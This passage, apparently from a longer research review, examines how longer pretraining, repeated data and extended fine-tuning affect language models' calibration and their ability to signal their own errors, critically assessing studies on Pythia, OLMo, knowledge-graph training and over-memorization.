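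Good calibration is also a poor proxy for separability. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC across models, with an average coefficient of −0.147. So even if ECE stayed flat during pretraining, confidence could be getting better or worse at picking out errors.

### Following one model through pretraining

The best-known checkpoint study is *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023). They used Pythia, a family of open models built for research on training. Models of every size in the family were trained on the same text in the same order, in roughly one pass. Zhu and colleagues followed the 1.4-billion-weight version from step 256 to the end of training at step 143,000, mostly at intervals that doubled each time.

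They gave each checkpoint three tasks. In the first, the model predicted the next token at random points in held-out text. ECE fell very early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising. In the second, the model predicted the first token of names and other entities in sentences from Wikipedia. The earliest checkpoints were almost always wrong, whatever their confidence, and both accuracy and calibration improved a good deal with training. The third task was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. ECE on this task fell until the last checkpoint, where it rose.

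Zhu and colleagues suggest that the final rise may be a sign of overfitting, but they call this a simple hypothesis, and it rests on only the last checkpoint. The earlier improvement on MMLU is also hard to interpret, because the model was barely better than chance throughout and could have lowered its ECE just by bringing its confidence down towards 25%. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar when they compared model sizes. Larger models had lower confidence within a narrower range, while accuracy stayed about the same. They interpreted this as greater awareness of the model's own limits, but the larger models could equally be behaving like Model A, whose confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC would have shown which interpretation was correct, but the study reports only accuracy and ECE.

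Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, found more worrying evidence that calibration can worsen during training. Durai trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps with five different seeds and divided each run into three phases. Between the first and second phases, the models became more confident and average ECE on held-out text rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. On news articles, which differed from the training text, it rose from 0.033 to 0.040. Neither recovered in the short final phase. Durai concludes that the last checkpoint isn't always the most reliable one to deploy.

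All five runs showed the same pattern, so it is probably real, but it is weak evidence about pretraining on fresh text. Durai trained the models on WikiText-2, a very small corpus for pretraining, and doesn't state how many times they went through it. Repeated passes alone could explain the rise. The effect on familiar text is also tiny, less than a tenth of a percentage point. The reported p-values are extremely small, but they come from tests over checkpoints, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are far from independent. Durai also placed the boundaries between phases by looking for peaks in confidence, which partly accounts for the higher confidence in the second phase.

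These results give little reason to think that calibration gets much worse during pretraining on fresh text. The largest clear change is the early improvement in Pythia. The small rise in GPT-2 may come from repeated data, and the late rise on MMLU needs to be replicated on other models.

### Signals inside the network

Two studies followed probes through the Pythia checkpoints. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a model's activations show in advance that it will fail to recall a fact. They gave it incomplete statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as a sentence that should end with the director of *Inception*, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, probe accuracy was at the baseline before any pretraining. It then rose quickly on the facts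 used to train the probe and more gradually on held-out ones. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that the signal appears early and soon levels off, with no sign of a later decline.

For the finished model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 on held-out facts. Its accuracy was 83.1%, only slightly above the baseline of 80.3%, which was high because one class was much more common than the other. Accuracy is also the only measure that Tamoyan and colleagues plot over training, so their curves could hide a moderate change in the AUROC. They counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens appeared among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A model can meet this standard and still give the wrong answer, so the probe detects whether the model has some trace of the fact, which is related to whether its reply is correct but not the same thing.

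*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* used a task in which the right answer is in the prompt. The model reads a list that pairs names with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the names. A probe on its activations tries to recover the correct task. With six pairs in the list, the results for Pythia-1.4B on 400 trials per checkpoint were:

| Training step | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs where the probe found the right answer | Wrong outputs where the model gave the right answer at least 1/6 probability |
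|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) | 45 (14%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) | 47 (15%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) | 46 (15%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) | 85 (31%) |

The model made somewhat fewer errors as training went on, and in far more of the remaining errors, the right answer could still be read from its activations. A disagreement between the probe and the output could then serve as a useful warning, as long as the two rarely disagree when the output is right. The table doesn't show how often they do, but a second experiment gives some indication. Whenever the probe and the output disagreed, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer and let the model continue. At step 8,000 this reduced overall accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At step 143,000 it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%, which would be very unlikely if the probe often disagreed with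 correct outputs.

These figures probably overstate what a deployer would get. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, so part of the rise could come from the choice of layer. They also ran a stricter comparison at the final layer, using new prompt wordings for the test. A probe on the activations found the right answer in only 14% of the late checkpoint's errors, while a classifier given only the model's output scores for the candidate answers found it in 18%. The researchers detected no advantage for either, so the information in the activations may also be present in the scores, even when the top-scoring answer is wrong. On these test prompts, the typical gap in score between the model's choice and the right answer fell from 2.9 to 1.6 over training, which is encouraging for the use of answer probability as a warning of errors.

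The rise in probe accuracy depends on model size. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights showed no reliable increase. In the study's Olmo 2 results, probe accuracy rose in the versions with 1 and 13 billion weights but showed no trend across six checkpoints of the 7-billion version. The code for the Olmo probes isn't public, so readers can't check how the researchers chose the layers.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why internal signals might take time to develop. False statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random. A model that detects a false statement can therefore predict the next one better. In the idealised case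 where a fraction ρ of passages are wholly true and the rest contain random answers, keeping track of which kind of passage it is reading lowers the model's loss on the next answer by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is a full bit when half the passages are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data of this kind. The models memorised the facts within a few steps. True and false statements became separable in their activations later, over a longer stretch of training, and this separation then lowered the loss. The order makes sense because a model can't detect that a statement contradicts a fact before it has learned the fact. If the same happens in real pretraining, stopping very early would produce a model that has learned many facts but has a poor internal signal for falsehood. The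 experiment concerns statements given to the model, so it doesn't show whether a model can use the same signal to detect errors in its own answers.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 report an AUROC at successive pretraining checkpoints, so the evidence on separability remains indirect. Tamoyan and colleagues report AUROC only for finished models, the study of paired lists reports probe accuracy instead, and the training curves of Ravfogel and colleagues come from artificial data. Still missing is a basic experiment that asks checkpoints of one large model the same factual questions and tests whether answer probability gets better or worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones as training goes on. The Pythia and Olmo checkpoints are public, so this would take fairly little compute.

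### Errors that form early and persist

Even if a model's error signals improve on average, it may never signal some of its errors. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested its grammar during training. They used 67 classes of sentence pairs, with 1,000 pairs per class, each pairing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. In 24 classes, the model assigned higher probability on average to the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. In nine other classes, it favored the ungrammatical sentences early but the grammatical ones late, and no class changed in the opposite direction.

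They suggest that the model first learns which words often follow one another, and gets stuck where this is misleading. For instance, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "is about" is roughly 650 times as common as "is irritating" in a large corpus of American English, so a model that looks only at neighbouring words will prefer the wrong sentence. Manna and colleagues considered 14 of the 24 persistent failures fair tests of this idea, and judged that 12 of those fitted it. They excluded the other ten because the test sentences were badly matched or the two kinds of sentence barely differed in probability, so the true number of persistent errors is probably lower than 24.

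The study measures which sentence the model prefers, not whether it is calibrated, and the training plan had 20 passes over the same text, so it doesn't show that the errors would remain after training on more fresh text. But it shows how a model could be well calibrated on average and still be systematically wrong on a particular kind of question, as long as it is underconfident elsewhere. Deployers therefore have a reason to check the error signal separately on the types of question that matter, since a good result on a broad benchmark can hide a group of confident errors.

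### Evidence from image classifiers

One controlled experiment found that longer pretraining raised calibration error, though in computer vision. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pretrained image classifiers for different numbers of steps on the same data, then fine-tuned them all on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They gave each training length its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the comparison is cleaner than one between checkpoints of a single run. For the larger of their two models, longer pretraining cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

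Minderer and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of steps the same, and this had little consistent effect on calibration. That makes repeated data a less likely cause, even though more steps on a fixed dataset means more passes over it. The fine-tuning stage could be responsible, since they measured calibration only afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues say that people who train image classifiers mainly want accuracy and often continue after the loss on test data has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch that loss and stop before it does. If they are right, the vision result is a poor guide to pretraining on fresh text, where the loss on new text normally keeps falling.

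The extra calibration error also did little practical harm. Minderer and colleagues simulated a user who can either accept a prediction and risk an error or reject it for a fixed penalty. The longer-trained model had the lower total penalty in most settings, because its gain in accuracy outweighed its loss in calibration.

### When more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

Base models are almost always trained further before they are deployed, and longer pretraining might make that later training more damaging. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on the same data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than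 the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. This put it roughly level with the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

The checkpoints all came from one run, in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights and 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They then either fine-tuned the models or added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise, or the same fine-tuning learning rate, did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first the base model improves faster than this sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still helps. With large enough changes to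 the weights, the sensitivity eventually outweighs the improvement, and the final model gets worse. Smaller changes delay this, but they also limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

It isn't clear how far this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, which the study doesn't establish, the 7-billion-weight runs were too short to show it. Llama 3 8B came closer, with 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

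The study measured task performance and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text), but not error signals. A model that loses knowledge in fine-tuning could become less confident about what it has lost, in which case its warnings would still work. It could also stay just as confident, which would be much worse for users. Perplexity rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A researcher could find out by fine-tuning the 2.3-trillion-token and 3-trillion-token checkpoints of OLMo-1B on the same data, then comparing their AUROC and confident errors on the questions whose correctness didn't change.

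## Testing the effect of repeated passes over the same facts

Developers repeat text when they run out of new text worth training on. The scoring rule then rewards a model for remembering passages as well as for predicting them. A model that reads the same page about a minor composer thirty times can learn to give the correct birth year a probability near 1. When asked about a composer it has never read about, it may give a year with almost the same confidence, even though it doesn't know the answer. This memorization account of how longer training could weaken an error signal predicts that loss on the training text will fall below loss on new text, and that confidence learned on memorized items will carry over to items the model doesn't know.

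### From memorised answers to overconfidence

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, connect the gap between old and new data to calibration. They start from

$$\text{TestECE} \le \text{TrainECE} + \left|\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}\right|$$

This holds for any two numbers, so by itself it implies nothing about neural networks. But Carrell and colleagues found two regularities in image classifiers. Calibration error on the training set was close to zero almost throughout training, even while the classifiers got many training images wrong. And the difference between test and training calibration error stayed below the difference between test and training error rates. Together these imply that test ECE is at most roughly the gap between test error and training error. Carrell and colleagues have no proof of either regularity, and they expect exceptions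 to both.

Their main experiment trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks. One copy was trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, and another on new images in every epoch. With repeated images, test ECE was below 0.05 early on, while test error was above 20%. By about the thousandth batch, the classifier gave most of its test predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. Test error was still falling at that point, but test ECE had started to rise, and it ended close to the test error. With new images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

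A model that gives every answer a probability near 1 has an ECE about equal to its error rate, because ECE is the gap between average confidence (about 1) and accuracy (1 minus the error rate).

The bound doesn't cover separability. If a model assigns 99.99% confidence to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones, its ECE is nearly as bad as it can be for that error rate, yet its AUROC is 1. If it assigns 100% to every answer, its AUROC is 0.5. Memorization could produce either pattern. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large gap in error rates allows poor calibration but doesn't guarantee it.

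### What repetition does to language models

Recent work on pretraining with repeated text supports the prediction about loss. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Loss on held-out text was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), held-out loss was lowest at epoch 16 of 100 and later rose well above its level after a single epoch.

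The turning point depends on how much text there is for each weight. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) fits the best number of epochs as

$$R^* \approx 4.5\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{0.51}$$

where U is the number of unique tokens and N the number of weights. Four times as much unique text per weight therefore about doubles the number of useful passes. For a model with 511 million weights and a billion unique tokens, the best number was about six. Models with 14 to 59 million weights showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs, so a small model can reread its data many times before this kind of overfitting appears.

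Overconfidence is only one possible reason for a rise in loss. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continued the pretraining of a model on a limited set of mathematical text for up to 180 epochs. Loss on high-entropy tokens, where the model's predictions are spread across many possible continuations, fell at first and then rose sharply. Further passes mainly reinforced the tokens that were already easy to predict. This fits the memorization account, since a model that puts most of its probability on one continuation where many are plausible will often have a high loss. But the experiment tracked loss and accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the model's confidence matched how often its answers were right.

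Yang and colleagues also found that averaging the predictions of independently trained models reduced the late rise in loss. In their simplified mathematical model, the part of the error that differs between trained models keeps growing late in training, while the shared part stays bounded. If real language models behave the same way, a second, separately trained model might disagree with some of the errors the first makes late in training, even where the first is fully confident. Nobody appears to have tested whether such disagreement can signal errors in repeated pretraining.

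Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, offer some evidence that a model can keep ranking right answers above wrong ones after it starts to overfit. They trained a conventional language model with a billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens and tracked the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice tests. After held-out loss began to rise, both the right and the wrong options became less probable, but the average gap between them kept widening, and test scores often kept improving. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model had become overconfident on some stretches of text while getting better at telling right options from wrong ones.

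Ni and colleagues' measure compares options within a question, whereas AUROC compares answers across questions. Suppose a model favours the right option by 2 units of log-probability on seven questions and a wrong option by 0.5 on the other three. The average gap in favour of the right option is 1.25, and every error can be identified by the model's weaker preference. After more training, the model favours the right option by 4 units on eight questions and a wrong one by 4 on two. The average gap has risen to 2.4 and accuracy has improved, but the preference is now equally strong for errors and right answers, so it no longer distinguishes them. Their result is therefore encouraging about accuracy but doesn't establish whether the model's confidence still signals its errors.

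### Training on a knowledge graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, ran the most direct early test of how repetition affects error detection. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. They converted triples from Google's knowledge graph into strings and trained transformers with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion weights on these strings alone. Each fact appeared once per epoch in the same form, so the number of epochs equalled the number of times a model had seen it.

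The researchers trained models on datasets of three sizes. On the smallest, with about 6.5 million triples, they trained for 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 or 200 epochs, using a separate run for each length. They trained for up to 20 epochs on a dataset ten times larger, and for one or two epochs on the full set of more than 550 million triples. To test a model, they gave it a subject and relation and had it write the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the recorded objects for that pair.

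On facts from the training set, longer training and larger models both reduced hallucinations. Models needed 20 or more epochs to get close to the lowest rate possible for their size. Even the largest model, trained longest on the smallest dataset, hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Always choosing the most probable token cut this to about 1.5%, but the model then named fewer of the valid answers when a question had several. At any given model size and number of epochs, larger datasets led to more hallucinations because there were more unrelated facts to learn.

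No model got its hallucination rate below 50% on facts outside the training set, which is unsurprising, since nobody can work out the tracks on an unfamiliar album from those on other albums. After many epochs the rate began to rise again, even as the models got better at recalling the facts they had trained on. If the regularities from image classifiers held here, a gap of about 45 percentage points in error would allow an ECE of up to about 0.45 on unseen facts. Hron and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so the true figure is unknown.

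They then tested whether a detector could catch the remaining hallucinations. For each language model, they trained separate detectors on five sampled answers from that model to every question. Some detectors judged the complete triple, while others used the model's activations to try to spot the first wrong token. They trained each kind in two ways, and fine-tuning an entire copy of the language model worked better than training only a new output layer.

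Detectors for the larger models were more accurate, but Hron and colleagues point out that this means little, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate if the model is wrong only 5% of the time. They therefore relied on the area under the precision-recall curve. By this measure the ranking reversed, and the fewer hallucinations a model produced, the lower its detector scored. They conclude that larger, longer-trained models hallucinate less but that their remaining hallucinations are harder to detect.

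### Harder to detect, or only rarer?

The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of hallucinations in the test data, although Hron and colleagues state that it doesn't. A random detector's area equals the hallucination rate, as Saito and Rehmsmeier note. Even the worst possible detector, which ranks every correct answer as more likely to be a hallucination than any actual hallucination, would get about 0.31 on a model that hallucinates half the time, but only 0.03 on one that does so 5% of the time. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) describes this minimum as the part of the area that any algorithm obtains "for free".

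Even a good detector's area under the precision-recall curve falls when hallucinations become rarer. For example, a detector whose false-alarm rate is always the ninth power of its recall has an AUROC of 0.9. Its area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.92 if half the answers are hallucinations and 0.70 if 5% are. That decline would look like a serious loss of detectability, though the detector separates right from wrong answers equally well at both rates. Hron and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the imbalance strongly affected their detectors and that they didn't try methods to adjust for it.

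Some of the decline may still be real. The larger models may have learned the facts whose errors were easiest to flag, or may have become more confident in the errors they still make. We can't tell from the published areas how much of the decline comes from either of these and how much from the base rate.

The evidence on training length is even weaker. The comparison of detectors uses models trained for 100 epochs on the smaller dataset and 20 on the larger one, so models trained on the same dataset differ in size but not in number of epochs. Hron and colleagues extend the conclusion to longer training because it also lowers the hallucination rate. They assume, without testing it, that detectability depends on the hallucination rate in the same way whether model size or training time has lowered it.

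The detectors also received only questions about facts in the language model's own training set. Their task was to detect when a model had failed to recall a fact it was trained on. The memorization account is mainly about confident answers to questions on facts outside that set, which these results don't test.

Correcting for the base rate wouldn't require any new training. For a detector with precision p at recall r on a model with hallucination rate e, the precision formula from Williams gives a false-alarm rate of

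$$\text{FPR}=\frac{r\,e\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-e)}$$

Converting precision and recall to a false-alarm rate at every point of a published precision-recall curve gives the ROC curve, and so the AUROC. For example, if a model hallucinates 5% of the time, a precision of only 0.5 at a recall of 0.8 still means false alarms on just 4% of right answers. One can also recompute the area under every precision-recall curve at the same base rate. *CoCoScore*, a text-mining paper, uses 10% to make its datasets comparable.

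A researcher would have to compare detectors for models of the same size trained for 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 and 200 epochs. Each detector should train on the same number of right and wrong answers, because models trained for longer make fewer errors and would otherwise give their detectors fewer wrong answers to learn from. The researcher would also need to compare results between two training lengths on facts that the models got right at both or wrong at both, and add a test on unseen facts. Hron and colleagues have trained language models for all six lengths, so anyone with access to them would need to train and score only the detectors.

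### Why size can't stand in for length

A larger model is in some ways like one that has trained for longer, since both memorise more. Yang and colleagues found that larger models reached their lowest held-out loss in fewer epochs. Ni and colleagues found that conventional models trained for 96 epochs on the same billion tokens did worse on benchmarks as their size increased from one to eight billion weights. So when data is scarce, larger models seem to overfit sooner.

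But model size and training length can also have different effects. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented people and events into OLMo's pretraining data. Each exposure raised the probability the model gave the new facts, and the increase was larger in a model with seven billion weights than in one with a billion. Later checkpoints, which had trained on more text, gained no more from each exposure than earlier ones.

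*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a worrying effect of model size. In long factual answers on one benchmark, the hallucination rate at the start of a response was 63% for Qwen3's 0.6-billion-weight model and 11% for its 32-billion-weight one. But by the end of a response, the rate had risen by 14% in relative terms for the 0.6-billion model and by 153% for the 32-billion one. In the four smaller models, Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is high when repeated samples disagree in meaning. It was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, so the models showed less doubt about an error when they had just made one. All of these are finished models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of training length. The semantic entropy figures also cover only false claims, so we can't tell how well the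 measure separated them from true ones.

### When confident errors about unknown people appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a model's confidence about people it knew and people it didn't during training. They invented 64,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city, and trained a transformer with 44 million weights on short biographies of them. Training ran for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person. They drew the sentences and their order afresh for each biography, so the wording of the facts varied. They also held back some sentence patterns for each person to test whether the model had learned the facts rather than particular strings.

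Because the attributes were assigned at random, we can calculate the expected loss of a model with no knowledge of individuals. With 100 degree subjects, it should give each a probability of 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61. No model can do better than this on average for people outside the training set. If a model puts 50% on one arbitrary subject and spreads the rest evenly, its expected loss rises to about 5.24. An average loss on unknown people above that of a model with no knowledge of individuals therefore reveals unfounded confidence, and this test doesn't require choosing bins as ECE does.

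The model learned in three phases. Very early, it learned which values each attribute could take and how common they were. Its loss then stayed on a long plateau, at the level expected without knowledge of individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model formed the attention patterns that later let it look up an attribute from a name. In the last phase, it began to recall facts about individuals, and accuracy rose from near zero.

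The model developed unfounded confidence at almost the same time as knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who were not in its training data, and its loss on them rose above the no-knowledge level shortly after the plateau ended, because it had stopped spreading its probability over all the possible values and begun to favor specific ones. The memorization account is therefore right that confidence carries over to unknown items, but in this experiment the carry-over began as soon as the model learned any individual facts, well before what is normally called overtraining.

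The wording kept changing, and the model could recall facts from sentence patterns it had never seen with that person's name, so it wasn't just memorising sentences either. A developer who tested this model only on new text about familiar people would find a small gap between old and new data and expect good calibration, but the problem shows up only with unfamiliar people. This matters for ordinary pretraining too, because a single pass over the text can include dozens of accounts of the same famous person.

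Part of the error signal remained. The model's top probability was lower on average for unknown people than for known ones, and its probabilities were more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are detectable to some extent. They report averages rather than an AUROC, so we don't know how often an unknown person gets a more confident answer than a known one. They also suggest that the difference could shrink as a model of fixed size learns about more people, because its internal representations of names would move closer together and become harder to tell apart. They leave testing this to future work. The run covers about 32 biographies per person, so it doesn't show how a few hundred would affect the difference.

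In real pretraining, a model sees thousands of other texts between two mentions of a rare fact and partly forgets it. Chang and colleagues measured this by showing OLMo invented passages ten times each, once every 100 steps, and then continuing normal pretraining. Exact copies raised the probability of the right answer more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the gains were similar. So a handful of scattered repeats in a large corpus probably affects a model's confidence much less than 100 consecutive epochs over a small one. The study tracked only the probability of correct answers, so it can't show whether the repeats also made the model more confident in wrong ones.

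### Worse calibration with fewer false statements

Unfounded confidence doesn't always come with more errors. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that, for arbitrary facts, a model's rate of false statements is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small correction terms. They measure miscalibration by comparing the model's probabilities for whole statements with how often those statements occur in the true distribution, so it differs from the ECE of a model's answers. A perfectly calibrated model trained on many facts that appear only once must therefore produce some false statements, while a miscalibrated one may be able to avoid them.

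Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to exploit this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by repeating only part of the data. In a simple model that counts pairs of neighbouring words, repeating the entire corpus changes nothing, because all the counts grow in proportion. Repeating a small part shifts probability towards those facts and away from rare combinations, many of them false. They then fine-tuned T5-small, an older language model, on synthetic biographies, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, false statements fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, which write text one token at a time as current chatbots do, the same late repetition increased the number of false statements. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced false statements by 8 to 10%.

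## Choosing how many epochs to fine-tune

Developers tend to choose the number of fine-tuning epochs by watching accuracy on held-out questions. They can miss a decline in the model's ability to signal its own errors, because accuracy may stay level for many epochs while the model's probabilities keep changing.

### Why loss can rise while accuracy stays level

At each position, the model computes a score z_j for every possible token j and converts the scores into probabilities p_j. If y is the token in the training reply, the gradient of the loss is

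$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of y in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's probability. The model's prediction is correct once y is the most probable token, but training keeps raising y's score and lowering the others until p_y reaches 1.

Higher confidence can raise the loss on held-out questions without changing any answers. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy. Its average loss is 0.50 if it gives every answer 80% confidence, and 0.93 if it gives every answer 99%. Accuracy and AUROC are the same in both cases, at 80% and 0.5. A rise in loss therefore doesn't show by itself that confidence has become less useful for detecting errors.

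With longer replies, the loss can also rise for a harmless reason. A maths problem often has several valid solutions, but the test set contains only one. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeated passes over the training data make a model favour the kind of solution it has memorised and give very low probability to the alternatives. The model can then reach the right answer but assign a very low probability to the test set's solution, which raises the loss.

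### The over-memorization experiments

Ruan and colleagues use the term over-memorization for a model that has memorised its training data so heavily that its perplexity on test solutions is high, even though its test accuracy is still good. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions, mostly with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. They tried five learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and trained for ten epochs.

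The learning rate largely determined when over-memorization began. After ten epochs at 2×10⁻⁶, the model still solved fewer than 70% of its training problems. At 2×10⁻⁴ and above, perplexity on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell and then rose while accuracy held steady. A lower rate of 2×10⁻⁵ only delayed the rise. In a 20-epoch run at that rate, perplexity reached 16, with accuracy still above 70%. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of an adapter, perplexity began to rise around the third epoch, earlier than with the other methods. They found the same pattern in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Among three sizes of Qwen2.5, it was stronger in the larger models.

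They then compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 of a LoRA run at 2×10⁻⁴. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but ECE rose from 0.145 to 0.204. By epoch 10, most answers had a confidence above 0.9. The later checkpoint also scored 2.1 points lower on average on six less familiar tests, and it lost more accuracy when the researchers added a harmless opening sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar change in a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, whose ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3% between early and late training while its accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

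The calibration result depends on an odd measure of confidence. Ruan and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over the entire worked solution, where most tokens are routine words and copied numbers. Even in a well-behaved model, there is little reason to expect that average to equal the chance that the final answer is right. The rise in the average between the two epochs is still informative, but recalibration might remove much of the resulting error. The experiment shows a loss of calibration, but they didn't measure separability, which is whether confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

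Some indirect evidence suggests that longer training may make agreement among samples a less reliable way to detect errors, because agreement misses any error the samples share. At epoch 10, repeated answers to the same question varied less in both wording and meaning than at the earlier checkpoint. The model was also less likely to get at least one answer right when given three or more attempts per question.

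### Changes in ranking across 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* tested the ranking of outputs directly. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school maths. They computed twelve confidence scores for each model, some based on token probabilities and others on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network, for a total of 216 combinations of task, model and score. They measured the ranking by PRR. They stopped training when results on 100 validation examples had not improved for two epochs.

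Compared with the original models, the PRR worsened in 112 combinations and improved in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant. This nearly even split suggests that fine-tuning does not consistently erode the error signal.

However, the even split is partly a result of how the researchers counted. Some scores, such as token entropy, are high when a model is unsure, and the researchers didn't reverse the sign of these scores before computing the PRR. Average token probability and average token entropy carry nearly the same information, so when the ranking improves, one shows a gain and the other a loss. For Flan-T5 on translation, the reported changes are +0.335 and −0.329.

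Average token probability doesn't have this problem, and its results are more favourable to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved the ranking in all six models on reading comprehension and in five of six on translation, but worsened it in four of six on maths. Comparing the end of the first epoch with the final checkpoint is a better test of longer training, and there the ranking improved in 15 of 18 cases. Many of these changes were smaller than the variation between seeds. The study's tables also disagree in places. For BART on maths, one table lists a change of −0.467, while another gives scores of 0 before fine-tuning and 0.024 after it. The size of any single change therefore deserves little weight, but neither comparison supports a claim that the ranking uniformly worsens.

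In separate runs of ten epochs, the PRR fell by as much as 0.290 between adjacent epochs. For average token probability, the largest such drop was 0.200, for Gemma 2 2B on reading comprehension. These are the worst cases among many combinations, so chance accounts for some of their size. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the PRR measured at epoch 4 will hold at epoch 5. Which score works best can also change during a run. For Qwen 2.5 14B on translation, one score based on the model's leading candidate outputs did well in the early epochs, and a different one did better later.

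Average token probability tended towards overconfidence. It rose between adjacent epochs for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task, often without a rise in quality. On reading comprehension and maths, this probability was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data. This fits the gradient argument, since fine-tuning makes familiar-looking text more probable whether or not it is correct.

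They report the opposite tendency, underconfidence, for agreement scores, but this may also be an effect of the sign. Their example score measures variation among outputs, so it falls when the outputs agree more. If they treated it as confidence without reversing it, an answer that became both better and more consistent would count as underconfident. Ruan and colleagues found less variation after long fine-tuning, which suggests more confidence. A developer should check the direction of an agreement score before correcting it.

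### How prior knowledge changes the result

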